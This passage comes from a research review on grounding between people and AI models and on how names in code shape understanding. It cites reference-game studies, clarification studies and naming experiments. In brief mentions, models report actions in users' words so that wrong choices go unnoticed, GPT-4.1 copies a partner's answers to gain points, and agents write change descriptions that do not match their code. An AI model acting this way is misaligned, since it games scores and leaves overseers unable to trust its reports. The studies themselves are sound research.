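The researchers conclude that the difference in prompting explains why the earlier studies got different results. Prompting does explain when models shorten their descriptions, but the earlier results hardly differed on that, since GPT-5 also stayed wordy until it was told not to in the second experiment. The results differed on accuracy, which was high with both prompts in the new games.

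The games also changed in other ways between January and June. In January, the model could reread the conversation from earlier rounds but could no longer see the pictures that went with it. The reasoning was that a person couldn't see the old pictures either, but a person remembers them, and the model had no other memory. It could read that it had once called a basket squat and dark, but it couldn't check which basket that was. The January prompt also told the director that the feedback from previous rounds showed different baskets, when they were the same ones in a new order. The June games supplied the old pictures, labelled by round, and the prompt said that the baskets were the same.

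These corrections probably account for much of the AI pairs' recovery. They also cast doubt on the January study's most striking result, that accuracy fell 15 points a round when a person was matching, because the director had the same faulty instructions and gap in its memory. The June games had no human players, so nobody has measured how much of that fall would remain with the corrections. I expect some would, because people matching for the same director lost accuracy about three times as fast as GPT-5.2 did. Mixed pairs also did worse than the others in the tangram game, where GPT-5 could see the earlier pictures. That experiment is better evidence that people and models have trouble settling on names.

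The January result may still be relevant outside the laboratory. An agent that resumes a long task from its own notes can have the names it used before but not the things they stood for. If it then reuses a name for something slightly different, or makes up a new one, its reader is in the same position as those matchers.

In January, Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%. This fits the suggestion that two copies of one model benefit from interpreting things similarly, but each pairing played only one or two games, with the same faulty set-up.

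### Success without pacts

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they agreed on them or because the model would always use those words. To distinguish these cases, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play another tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. They then created artificial pairs by taking rounds from two games in which different players described the same figure at about the same stage, and treating the two rounds as one conversation. Both speakers had described the figure before, but not to each other. If partners develop their own names for figures, the artificial pairs should share less wording than the real ones.

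When people talked to each other, about one turn in five in the real conversations contained wording that the partners shared, compared with hardly any in the artificial ones. For GPT-5, the figure was 98% in both. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, using descriptions that would have been much the same with any partner.

This comparison would probably have missed a small private vocabulary. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 words, against 7 for people, so almost any two of them have something in common. The games also ended whenever a model gave away the answer, so each figure came up only 1.7 times per game, against 3.9 for people. That left very little time to form a pact. GPT-5 didn't need pacts to succeed, but the experiment can't show that it is unable to form them.

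The result can be reconciled with the tangram game in which the AI pairs climbed from 56% to 99%. GPT-5 may describe a figure in nearly the same way to everyone. Its copy would then improve by learning, from being shown the right answer, which figure the description belongs to.

Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had earlier shown in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* that a good score can mislead. In their game, two partners each see three photographs and must work out which ones they have in common. Copies of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, not far below the human average of 16.6, but they used 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. GPT-4.1 also tended to copy its partner's answers, which earns points whenever the two players happen to have the same right answers, even if they haven't understood each other.

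The lack of pacts partly helps an overseer. Someone who reads a long description that GPT-5 would have given to anybody has missed nothing he needed, unlike Schober and Clark's latecomers. Problems are more likely when somebody wants the models to be brief. In the June games, even some of the models' own copies failed on labels like "dark round basket", which fitted more than one basket. Training can also encourage short names, as *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) does by rewarding a model both for being understood and for using few words.

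This evidence all comes from games with pictures chosen because they have no ordinary names. Models have read a lot of code, so people and models may well understand each other better when they discuss it. The samples were small, with only 17 pairs in the arrangement most like reviewing. OpenAI has released newer models since, and GPT-5.5 has played the basket game, but only with itself.

### Do models check that they have understood?

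Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied ordinary chatbot conversations instead of tasks with tangrams or baskets. They took the conversations from two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, and used a model to label the purpose of each turn. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models in 2%. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The models tended to supply extra material instead of asking, and 45% of their turns contained more than the user had reasonably requested.

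The first of these gaps is weak evidence against the models. In a third collection, a person played the assistant, and those human assistants also clarified in just 2% of their turns. But users corrected the human assistants in only 3% of turns, compared with 18% for the models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that people can manage with few questions when they guess right. The models did fall well short of the human assistants on follow-up questions.

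Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of opening messages showed the user dealing with some failure of understanding, and after such a message, the next one did too 30% of the time.

Shaikh and colleagues then collected 1,740 real opening requests and tested whether models would ask a question when one was needed. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of the requests that needed one.

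Those models are old now, but newer ones do the same. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question and still rarely ask what the user meant. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models programming tasks with ambiguous requirements, and nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the task called for. Letting a model think for longer could improve its code but didn't lead it to ask more questions. If someone asks for a reminder to "active customers", a model like this will probably choose a meaning without asking.

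The user may then have no way to tell which meaning the model chose. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle. A person sees the finished pattern and tells the model which piece to place. The model has 24 similar pieces to choose from, and the person can't see which one it takes. If the person asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the model usually picks one and reports back in the person's own words. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. Yet when asked separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, the models gave less certain answers as the instructions grew vaguer.

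The researchers showed 210 people messages from recorded games and asked whether the model had placed the right piece. When people saw only the model's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and an expression of doubt to messages about wrong placements. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the correct ones. This required the researchers to know which placements were wrong. When they instead put the doubts where the model had been least certain, people made no better decisions, and the doubts could do more harm than good.

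The participants were judging somebody else's game and had nothing to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to catching a misreading as it happens. A reviewer is in the same position when she asks an agent to notify "the active accounts" and it reports that it has notified "the active accounts". She recognises her own phrase, but she can't tell from it which customers got the message.

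## How much do names in code affect what a reader understands?

Names affect understanding a good deal, and a name that suggests the wrong thing can be worse than one that suggests nothing. Renaming a variable everywhere it appears doesn't change how a program runs, but people reading the code rely on names, which are often the only clue to what the code is for. Names also make up most of the text. Deissenboeck and Pizka (2006), in *Concise and consistent naming*, found that they accounted for 72% of the characters in the source code of Eclipse, a large programming tool.

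Here is one Python function with three sets of names:

```python
# Good names
def average_without_extremes(scores):
    kept = sorted(scores)[1:-1]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)

# Meaningless names
def f(a):
    b = sorted(a)[1:-1]
    return sum(b) / len(b)

# Misleading names
def average_of_valid_scores(scores):
    valid = sorted(scores)[1:-1]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

All three versions sort the scores, drop the lowest and the highest, and average the rest. Someone reading the first version expects this from the name and only has to check that `[1:-1]` removes one score from each end. Someone reading the second has to work it out from the code, and still won't know why anybody wants this number. The third version suggests that it removes invalid scores, such as typing errors, so a reader who believes this may not look closely at `[1:-1]`. If the scores are 7, 8, 9, 900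 and 950, the function drops the 7 and the 950, keeps the 900, and returns about 306.

### Letters, abbreviations and words

In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) compared meaningful names with nearly meaningless ones. Their 128 participants ranged from students to professionals with more than forty years of experience. Each participant read up to twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines, half of them textbook algorithms and half taken from working software. Every function came in three versions with different variable names. In a function that finds prime numbers, for example, one variable was called `pn`, `isPriNum` or `isPrimeNumber`. The researchers removed all comments and hid the name of the function itself.

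Participants read a function for a minute or two. Then, with the code off the screen, they described what it did and rated how sure they were. Two of the researchers marked the descriptions from 0 to 5. Finally, participants looked at a list of six names and tried to pick out the ones they had seen.

| Names in the code | Mark for the description | Confidence (5 = very sure) | Names recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
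| Single letters | 3.10 | 3.07 | 72% |
| Abbreviations | 3.72 | 3.55 | 81% |
| Full words | 3.91 | 3.68 | 81% |

Participants did significantly worse on all three measures with single-letter names, while their results with abbreviations and full words did not differ significantly. But when the researchers analysed each of the twelve functions separately, the marks differed significantly for only three. Names matter more when readers have fewer other clues to what the code does. Participants recognised quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, whatever the names were, presumably because they had seen its structure before.

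People who saw single-letter names understood less, but on average they were also less confident, and a reviewer who is unsure can look further. The averages don't show how many people were both confident and wrong.

A later experiment measured how quickly 72 professional C# developers found mistakes in code. Each developer looked for a logic mistake in each of three 15-line functions, one with full words as names, one with abbreviations and one with single letters. A comment at the top explained what the function should do and what the variables stood for. The developers found the mistakes about 19% faster with full words than with the other two kinds of name, and abbreviations were no better than letters. When the same developers looked for missing brackets and semicolons, which they could find without understanding the code, the names made no difference. With single letters, they returned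 to the comment more often, probably because they had forgotten what the letters meant. The analysis left out anyone who failed to find a mistake in three attempts, so we can't tell from it whether the names caused misreadings.

These two experiments had different results for abbreviations, perhaps because they used different kinds. Lawrie and colleagues mostly used familiar ones, such as `cnt` for "count", and asked a professional programmer to supply the rest. The C# experiment kept a few familiar ones but shortened most words by a fixed rule, which turned `request` into `rqs`. An abbreviation helps only if the reader can work out the original word. The difference may also come from the tasks, since one experiment graded descriptions and the other timed a search.

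Readers can also confuse similar names. In the recognition test, participants often remembered what a variable stood for but not the form of its name. They mixed up `n` with `num`, and most often `buf` with `buffer`. Lawrie and colleagues think a program containing both forms would probably be harder to understand, though they did not test one. *Identifier Name Similarities* (2025) sorts similarities between names into types, because a name that is clear on its own may mislead when another looks like it.

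### When the original names mislead

In those experiments, the researchers had made sure the full names were good. *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) tested whatever names the original programmers had chosen. The researchers took six methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular Java libraries and asked nine professional developers at one company to explain what each did. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others first saw `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, and the researchers then revealed the real names in two stages. The researchers hid the method's own name from all the developers.

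| What the method does | Original names from the start | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5 to 8 minutes | 7 to 19 minutes |
| Finds the first of several phrases in a text | 2 to 7 minutes | 12.5 to 22 minutes |
| Extracts the text between two markers | 6 to 15 minutes | 15 to 18 minutes |
| Repeats a text several times | 3.5 to 6.5 minutes | 5 to 11 minutes |
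| Replaces several characters at once | 4.5 to 10 minutes, two of four wrong | 8 to 12 minutes, all correct |
| Shortens a text by cutting its middle | One wrong, one gave up after 21 minutes | Similar times, all correct |

The original names clearly helped with the first three methods. With the last two, the developers who had the names from the start made more mistakes.

The method that replaces characters takes a text and two sets of characters. If the sets are "ab" and "xy", every *a* becomes *x* and every *b* becomes *y*. The original programmer named the sets `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and gave both the type String, which normally holds a piece of text. Three of the four developers who saw these names quickly decided that the method replaces one piece of text with another, so that "ab" would become "xy" only where the two letters stood together. Only one of the three changed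 his mind after studying the code. In the method that shortens a text, a variable called `targetSting` (sic) held a number.

With so few people, one or two mistakes could be chance. The developers who started with single letters also saw the real names eventually, so they may have done better because they had to read the code first. If so, a reviewer could avoid being misled by reading the code before trusting its names, but she would lose much of the time that good names save. Avidan and Feitelson did not set out to find bad names, but they found naming problems in three of the six methods.

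Good names can also draw attention to details. The method that reverses part of a list subtracts 1 so that it stops just before the end position it receives. All six developers who began with single-letter names missed this detail until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`. One of them said, "I saw the -1 but did not treat it right".

The developers said that parameter names had helped them more than local variable names 79% of the time. Parameters are the values a function receives from outside, and local variables are the ones it creates for its own use. A reader sees the parameters first, and can usually see how the code computes a local variable. However, the developers had to say what the whole function did, which probably favoured parameters. When both kinds of name contained the same clue, as with `open` and `openLen`, developers could rely on whichever they saw first.

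### Rules for naming

Most style guides deal with the form of a name, such as where the capital letters go, and then tell programmers to make names "meaningful". Deissenboeck and Pizka tried to define what that should mean. They treat a program as having a set of concepts *C*, a set of names *N*, and a relation *R* that links names to concepts. They then set three rules:

- **Consistency:** *R* is one-to-one, so every concept has exactly one name and every name stands for exactly one concept.
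- **Correctness:** the identifier is the name of the concept that the code implements, or of a more general concept.
- **Conciseness:** the identifier is the name of exactly that concept.

"Conciseness" here means precision more than brevity. In their example, `permutation` is a concise name for a function that rearranges a list into its possible orders. `load` would be incorrect, and `transformation` would be correct but far too broad, because a permutation is only one kind of transformation.

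Names can be inconsistent in two ways. A homonym is one name with several meanings, such as `file` for both a file and its name. Synonyms are several names for one thing, such as the "request" that became a "job" in the agent's notes earlier. Deissenboeck and Pizka found both in a program of about 13,000 lines that twelve students had worked on. The code used eight names, from `x` and `apos` to `absolutePosition`, for two concepts, a position in the whole body of code and a position within one file. Students who had to extend the program could never be sure which position a name referred to.

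The same program also shows how an accurate name can become misleading when the code changes. At first the program compared code line by line, so `line` was accurate. Then the students made it compare larger or smaller units, but left the name `line` in many places. When they later brought back line-by-line comparison as an option, `line` meant an actual line in some places and a unit in others. Eventually people working on the program used the names for lines and units almost at random. The evidence comes from one project with no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much time the bad names wasted.

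The rules also don't cover every misreading. `active_accounts` satisfies all three if the company's code always uses "active" to mean "not closed", but a new reviewer can still misread it. The rules keep names consistent within a program, but she needs the names to mean what she expects, or at least a way to find out where they don't. She could find out from Deissenboeck and Pizka's proposed dictionary, which stores a description of every identifier, if she thought to look up a word she already knows.

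### Names that contradict the code

Some names contradict the code or comments beside them. Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015), in *Linguistic antipatterns*, collected 17 kinds of contradiction from open-source projects. For example, the name `isValid` suggests that a method returns yes or no, but in one project it returned a number. In Eclipse, `getMethodBodies` returned nothing. In another project, a comment described a setting named `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` as a pattern for what to exclude.

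The researchers showed examples with and without contradictions to 30 developers who did not know the code. These developers judged the contradictions to be poor practice 69% of the time. Fourteen developers who worked on the projects did so 51% of the time, even though the researchers had first explained each kind of contradiction to them. Developers who are used to a name may stop noticing that it is odd, or they may know a good reason for it. The 14 project developers removed 5 of the 47 contradictions that the researchers pointed out.

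This is evidence of what developers dislike, but nobody tested whether the names made them misunderstand the code. Most of the contradictions were rare. For example, a detection tool found that 2.65% of methods whose names suggest they only fetch a stored value did something more. These were 0.05% of all methods, and the tool was right about 72% of the time. Misleading names are probably more common than this, because the tool looks for clashes between a name and its type, comment or code, and so would not flag `active_accounts`.

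### How often do two programmers choose the same name?

Different people rarely choose the same name for the same thing. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) described short programming problems to 234 students and professionals and asked them to name things. Many of the descriptions were in Hebrew, so that participants could not simply copy English words into their names. When an English description of a credit card scheme mentioned a "benefit", almost everyone used that word, while people who read the Hebrew version also wrote "treat", "gift" and "bonus".

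The researchers estimated the chance that two people would choose the same name by squaring the share of people who chose each name and adding up the squares. Across 47 sets of answers, the median was 6.9%. The true chance is a little lower, because the formula counts each person as matching themselves. In one case, 41 people chose 40 different names, and the formula still gave 2.5%.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave people actual code with the variable names removed and found a median of 6.0%. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) replaced key words in the descriptions with emoji and found 4.9%.

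These figures are a little below the roughly 10% that Brennan and Clark found for people naming common objects in separate conversations, but they come from a stricter test, which counts `max_benefits` and `max_benefits_per_month` as different names although they share most of their meaning. Alpern and colleagues looked at the ideas in the names and found much more agreement. For a constant that held the number of points for each correct answer in a quiz, 95% of the names included "score", "points" or an abbreviation of one of them. But some people connected the points with the question and others with the answer, and only some mentioned that the answer had to be correct.

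So programmers mostly agree on the main idea and disagree on what else is worth including. This also makes it hard to apply Deissenboeck and Pizka's third rule, which requires a name to match its concept exactly, because somebody first has to decide how finely to divide the concepts. People in a conversation settle such differences as they go, but a reader of finished code has to accept the writer's choices.

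### Understanding other people's names

Readers can understand a name they didn't choose. Feitelson and colleagues also showed participants function names and parameters without the code, and asked what they meant. For `arrangeFilesByName(files)`, 98 out of 100 said that it sorts files. But people who agreed on the main idea could still disagree about what the code would do.

Forty-nine people thought that `pay(hours, rate)` in a program for a factory calculates how much a worker should get, and 36 thought that it transfers the money. Only one person mentioned both possibilities. When people wrote the line of code that changes an image's width in `resize(factor)`, 60% multiplied the width by the factor, 22% set the width equal to the factor, and 5% divided by it. When asked what `add` would return for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], 71% added the numbers in pairs to get [5, 7, 9], and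 21% joined the lists. Four people noticed that it could be either.

The researchers deliberately made the last two questions ambiguous, but not the one about `pay`. Participants may also have had doubts they didn't write down. Still, most settled on one meaning, and many would have been wrong whichever meaning a particular program used. A reviewer who approves a call to `pay` without opening the function could think she is approving a calculation when the call sends money.

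### From short functions to whole programs

Most of these experiments asked people to explain or correct fewer than forty lines of code. In some ways the experiments exaggerate the importance of variable names. Lawrie and colleagues hid the function names and removed the comments, and Avidan and Feitelson's developers could not run the code. A working programmer has function names and comments, and can run the code, read documentation and ask colleagues.

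But in a large program, readers see many functions only by name. Deissenboeck and Pizka cite a commercial program with a function called `mr_mr_1`. A comment inside the function would help anyone who opened it, but not people reading the many other places that use it. The questions about `pay` and `resize` are closer to this situation than the experiments in which people could read the whole function. No experiment here had people read a large program, so we don't know which effect is bigger.

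A reviewer might also ask another AI model to check the code, but models rely on names too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested models on code with confusing or meaningless names and found that such names affected the models' performance. The tests were deliberately harsh and don't show how often models fail on ordinary projects, but a name that misleads the reviewer could well mislead the second model too.

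### Meaning matters more than length

The experiments suggest that it matters most whether a name gives the reader the right idea. Length has smaller and less consistent effects. Longer names can carry more meaning, but they are harder to remember. In Lawrie and colleagues' experiment, each extra syllable in a function's names lowered recognition by about 1.4%. Feitelson and colleagues cite an experiment by Scanniello and colleagues in which full names did not help novices find and fix faults. The results for abbreviations seem to depend more on whether readers can recover the word than on how many letters they see.

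A few letters can make a large difference to what a name conveys. Newman, Peruma and colleagues (2025), in *On the structure and semantics of identifier names*, give the example of `warn_if_error`, where "if" shows that the warning is conditional. The name `warn_error` would leave that out. The researchers studied how programmers use such small words, but did not measure how well readers understand them.

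Experiments on choosing names support the same conclusion. Feitelson and colleagues taught another group of people to choose the ideas a name should include, then the words, and then how to combine them. Two judges preferred the resulting names to the earlier ones by about two to one. Alpern and colleagues found a similar benefit, but not from simply telling people that longer names are better. That advice barely changed what people wrote, so this was a weak test of length itself.

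Letter case at least helps show where each word in a name begins, so `IllegalArgumentException` is easier to split into words than `illegalargumentexception`. None of the experiments described here compared styles of capitals or underscores. Whatever the style, a misleading word can be as easy to read as an accurate one.

A computer can easily measure the length and case of names, but somebody has to read the code to tell whether a name is accurate. If names on GitHub have grown longer since programmers began using AI, we couldn't tell from that alone whether people understand them better or worse.

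## Have names in code changed since AI began to write it?

Names in code have changed, at least in form. They have grown longer, and their style now varies less between projects. Some of this began before AI tools were common, and it is hard to tell how much AI has added. Researchers have barely studied whether the names are accurate.

### Which projects use AI?

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) has the largest count. It covers public GitHub repositories (projects stored with their history of changes) created between 2015 and September 2025 in six programming languages. It describes each project by 27 features, nine each for the names of functions, parameters and variables. The nine are the average number of characters, the average number of words, and the shares of names that are a single word, have one character, have two characters, contain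 a digit, are all capitals, use snake_case (as in `active_accounts`), or use camelCase (as in `activeAccounts`).

To compare projects with and without AI, the researchers took projects created in September 2025 and searched the messages that programmers attach to each saved change. They put a project in the AI group if even one message mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek.

This is a weak label, since a message may mention ChatGPT because the project is a chatbot, and a programmer who pastes in code from a chat window may not mention it at all. The search matched only 0.8% of the Java projects and 6.1% of the Rust projects, with the other languages in between. A far larger share of programmers was using AI by then, so the comparison group must also contain plenty of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. The groups may also differ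 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as how experienced the programmers are.

### Longer and more uniform names

Even so, all three kinds of name were longer on average in the AI group, in all six languages. Python function names had 16.0 characters in the AI group and 13.7 in the other. They had 2.75 words instead of 2.45, or about one extra word in every three names. Function names in the AI group also followed the style that was already usual in each language more often:

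| Language | Usual style | AI mentioned | AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |

Tamura and Tsugawa then tested, without using the messages, whether projects in general were becoming more alike. They grouped nearly 1.1 million projects by the quarter in which they began and scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, which made each project a point *z* with 27 coordinates. They measured diversity as *D*, the average distance ‖*z*ᵣ − *z*ₛ‖ over all pairs of projects *r* and *s* from the same language and quarter.

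For Python, *D* fell about 20%, from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025. This is equivalent to two projects going from differing by 27% of the range on every feature to differing by 21%. The most recent projects in the other languages were also more alike than those just before them, but the earlier trends varied. JavaScript projects had grown more alike in the 2010s and then less alike in the early 2020s. TypeScript projects had grown less alike for years before the trend reversed sharply.

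A lower *D* means that projects are less spread out, but they could be gathering around a style other than the AI group's. The dates are also approximate, because Tamura and Tsugawa analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it in 2025 and early 2026. A project from 2019 might contain names that somebody added years later.

Local naming habits have survived. The study counts two programmers as neighbours if they have contributed to the same project. In every language except Rust, names were more similar between neighbours' projects than between those of people two steps apart, and less similar still at three steps. This was still true of the newest projects. Neighbours may learn from each other, but they may also share code or an employer with a style guide. Even when two people choose names of similar length and style, they may not mean the same thing by "active".

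### How much of this is older than AI?

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, looked at a narrower set of projects, 22,074 repositories linked from research papers between 2020 and 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. (These figures are lower than Tamura and Tsugawa's, but the two studies used different projects and different ways of averaging.)

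To find out whether this matched the habits of AI models, the researchers had models solve problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, either from scratch or by revising a person's solution. They compared the results with solutions submitted before 2020, to be sure that people had written them. The models used more snake_case and longer function names than people did, and most of the models avoided single letters and names ending in digits. In one example, a model renamed the variable `ml` to `max_length`, a name that has also become more common on GitHub.

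The match is suggestive, but contest code exaggerates the difference between people and models, because contestants write quickly and don't expect anyone else to read their code. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports a median variable name length of about two characters in contest solutions and eight in more ordinary classes.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were widely used, though they think models probably accelerated them. In C and C++, for example, snake_case became more common throughout the period from 2020. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake_case for functions, and tools that enforce such rules were common before ChatGPT. Variable names in C and C++ even became shorter, although every model in the comparison tended to use longer ones.

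### What happens when a tool suggests the name

Experiments can separate the influence of AI from older trends. *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot* (Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, 2024) reports a small one, run before agents were common. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, suggested code as the programmer typed. Twelve computer science undergraduates did three short tasks in Java, such as describing game characters that move around a grid. In one task they could accept Copilot's suggestions with a keystroke, in another they could see the suggestions but had to type out any they wanted, and in a third Copilot was off.

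The researchers measured how predictable the names were by calculating their entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of students who chose each name. Four students named each thing in each condition, so *H* runs from 0 bits, when all four agree, to 2 bits, when all four differ. For something that reads and writes data, all four students who could accept Copilot's suggestions wrote `DataSource`, and so did all four who could only see them. The four without Copilot wrote `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`.

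Entropy averaged 1.04 bits higher with Copilot off than with it on, and 0.90 bits higher than when students could only see the suggestions. So most of the effect came from seeing a name rather than from saving keystrokes. Students replaced 11% of the names Copilot suggested when they could accept them with a keystroke, but 26% of the names they had first typed themselves without Copilot. Three students said they could have improved on a suggestion but it "just wasn't worth the effort".

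Predictable names may be easier for a stranger to understand, but they can leave out what is unusual about the code. In one task, students had to name a character that moves one square at a time. With Copilot on, most chose `Movable`. Without it, the names ranged from `Move`, which is vague, to `TakesSingleStep`, which includes the one-square limit. A reader will understand `Movable` immediately and may not think to check for a limit. But only one of the researchers compared the quality of the names, and only informally.

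### A few models advising many people

Programmers who take suggestions from the same few models can end up with more similar names in their code, even if they never copy each other. The effect would be stronger if the models also resembled each other. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that five models, including GPT-4, differed from human programmers in similar ways, apart from some variation in layout. The models completed Python functions from real projects. Three annotators then compared 1,179 correct answers line by line with the original programmers' versions and found 24 kinds of difference in style.

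Models and programmers differed least in the meaning of their names and comments, with differences in 7.5% of answers, compared with 73.1% for the choice of expressions and statements. But each task supplied the function's name and parameters, so the models chose only the names inside the function. Some models created more of these names than people did. To split a version number into its parts, the programmer wrote one line with a variable called `p`, while GPT-4 first stored the parts in a variable called `parts`.

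Models adapt to the code they are given, which works against this convergence. Xu and colleagues compared the words in each solution with those in the human one and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's Python solutions scored 0.25 when it started from scratch and 0.50 when it revised the person's code. For Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 0.23 and 0.85. An agent editing an old project will therefore probably use more of that project's names than it would if it wrote the code from scratch, which may help explain why local habits survive. However, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that developers had to keep steering agents towards their project's conventions.

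Models also tend to lengthen names when people ask for better ones. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025), four models corrected names in scientific code. When Llama changed a name, the new one had about 66% more words on average. Gemini added the least and left about two thirds of the names unchanged.

### Models need readable names too

Models, like people, do better with descriptive names, so the evidence so far is against the worry that names might stop making sense to people as models write more code for other models to read. *Variable Naming Impact on AI Code Completion* gave eight small models 500 Python examples to complete, with seven styles of naming. Their completions were closest in meaning to the intended code with descriptive names, scoring 0.874, and furthest with scrambled ones, scoring 0.802. A single larger model wrote the examples,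 renamed the variables and judged the results, so its biases may have affected the scores.

Larger models have the same weakness. Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise a program that plays the game Minesweeper. With the original names, it recognised the game, but with meaningless names it only described changes to a grid line by line. Across a set of such programs, its summaries' average score, which GPT-4o itself assigned, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Removing the names also made models worse at predicting a program's output, even though the output doesn't depend on names. In one set of programs, correct predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1%.

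Developers who want good results from AI therefore have a reason to keep names descriptive. The models in these experiments are now old, so this could change if newer models don't need descriptive names. Descriptive names can also be wrong. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately scrambled code and kept plausible but false names.

### None of these counts tests accuracy

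The counts of names on GitHub don't show whether a name is accurate or misleading. An earlier example gave the same function two names. The accurate one, `average_without_extremes`, has 24 characters and three words, and the misleading one, `average_of_valid_scores`, has 23 characters and four words. Both are in snake_case. If every programmer on GitHub switched from the first kind of name to the second, Tamura and Tsugawa's 27 features would barely change. They acknowledge that the features describe the form of names and not their "semantic appropriateness".

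*Understanding before Naming!* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing accuracy. The researchers took 200 Java and 200 Python functions, removed the names, and had five small or older models suggest new ones. Six experienced people rated how well the suggestions fitted, using the original name as a reference. The five models also rated names, and their ratings agreed with the people's ratings better than the usual scores did, which count the words a suggestion shares with the original. The researchers then used the models' ratings to show that models choose better names if they first summarize what the code does. This means the models were partly judging their own work.

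But the researchers point out that the original name may itself be vague or wrong. And nobody was asked to say what a function did after seeing only its new name, which is the situation in which a name would mislead a reviewer.

Other research on renaming relies even more heavily on the original names. *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025) gives a model partial credit for names that resemble the original, so `json` scores about 89 out of 100 when the original was `jsonValue`. The paper's model sometimes inserted "highly specific names in unrelated contexts", which could mislead a reviewer because a specific name suggests that whoever chose it knew what the code was for.

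*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) checks agents' descriptions of code changes against the code. No one seems to have done a comparable check of the names that current agents choose.

### One programmer's complaint

*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, an August 2026 post on John D. Cook's blog, is less reassuring than the counts. It reports one programmer's experience of writing mostly Python with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The agent didn't use gibberish names like `a87275`, but it often invented terms that a reader couldn't immediately understand, and it left numbers unexplained instead of naming them. It also built functions around ideas that didn't fit the subject of the program. When the programmer objected, the model replied that it was "naming implementation mechanics instead of stating intent". Models often agree with criticism,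 so this reply adds little to the programmer's own judgement.

The complaint is compatible with the counts. Suppose an agent calls a function `run_warm_ledger_pass`. The name is long, uses four ordinary words and is in correct snake_case, but a reader who didn't see the agent choose "warm" can't know what it means. She will probably notice that she doesn't know. If the agent had called the function `update_recent_accounts`, she might have assumed her own meaning for "recent" and read on.

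The programmer warns against generalising from one person's experience, and found that better written instructions helped. Wider evidence suggests that developers seldom report problems with names. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) draws on 230 fixes on GitHub, 453 exchanges with ChatGPT and 185 passages from interviews to collect problems that developers blamed on AI. Unclear or inconsistent names seem to account for only nine cases, and unexplained numbers for one.

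Agents don't often go back to improve names either. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched nearly 1.4 million changes by agents and found that only 0.3% mentioned readability or clarity. In a sample of those, 14.3% dealt with bad names, compared with 20.3% in an earlier study of changes by people. Agents may overlook bad names or have fewer to fix.

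The nine cases are also a poor guide to how many names mislead people, because developers can report only what they notice. In one fix that Tufano and colleagues describe, Copilot had called `selectRelevantChunks` where it should have called `selectChunks`. The developer, who had first thought the problem was elsewhere, partly blamed "my poor review skills". That mistake was noticed because it caused a bug. A misleading name on a function that works may not cause one, so developers may have no reason to look at it again.

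## Is the prose that AI writes harder to understand?

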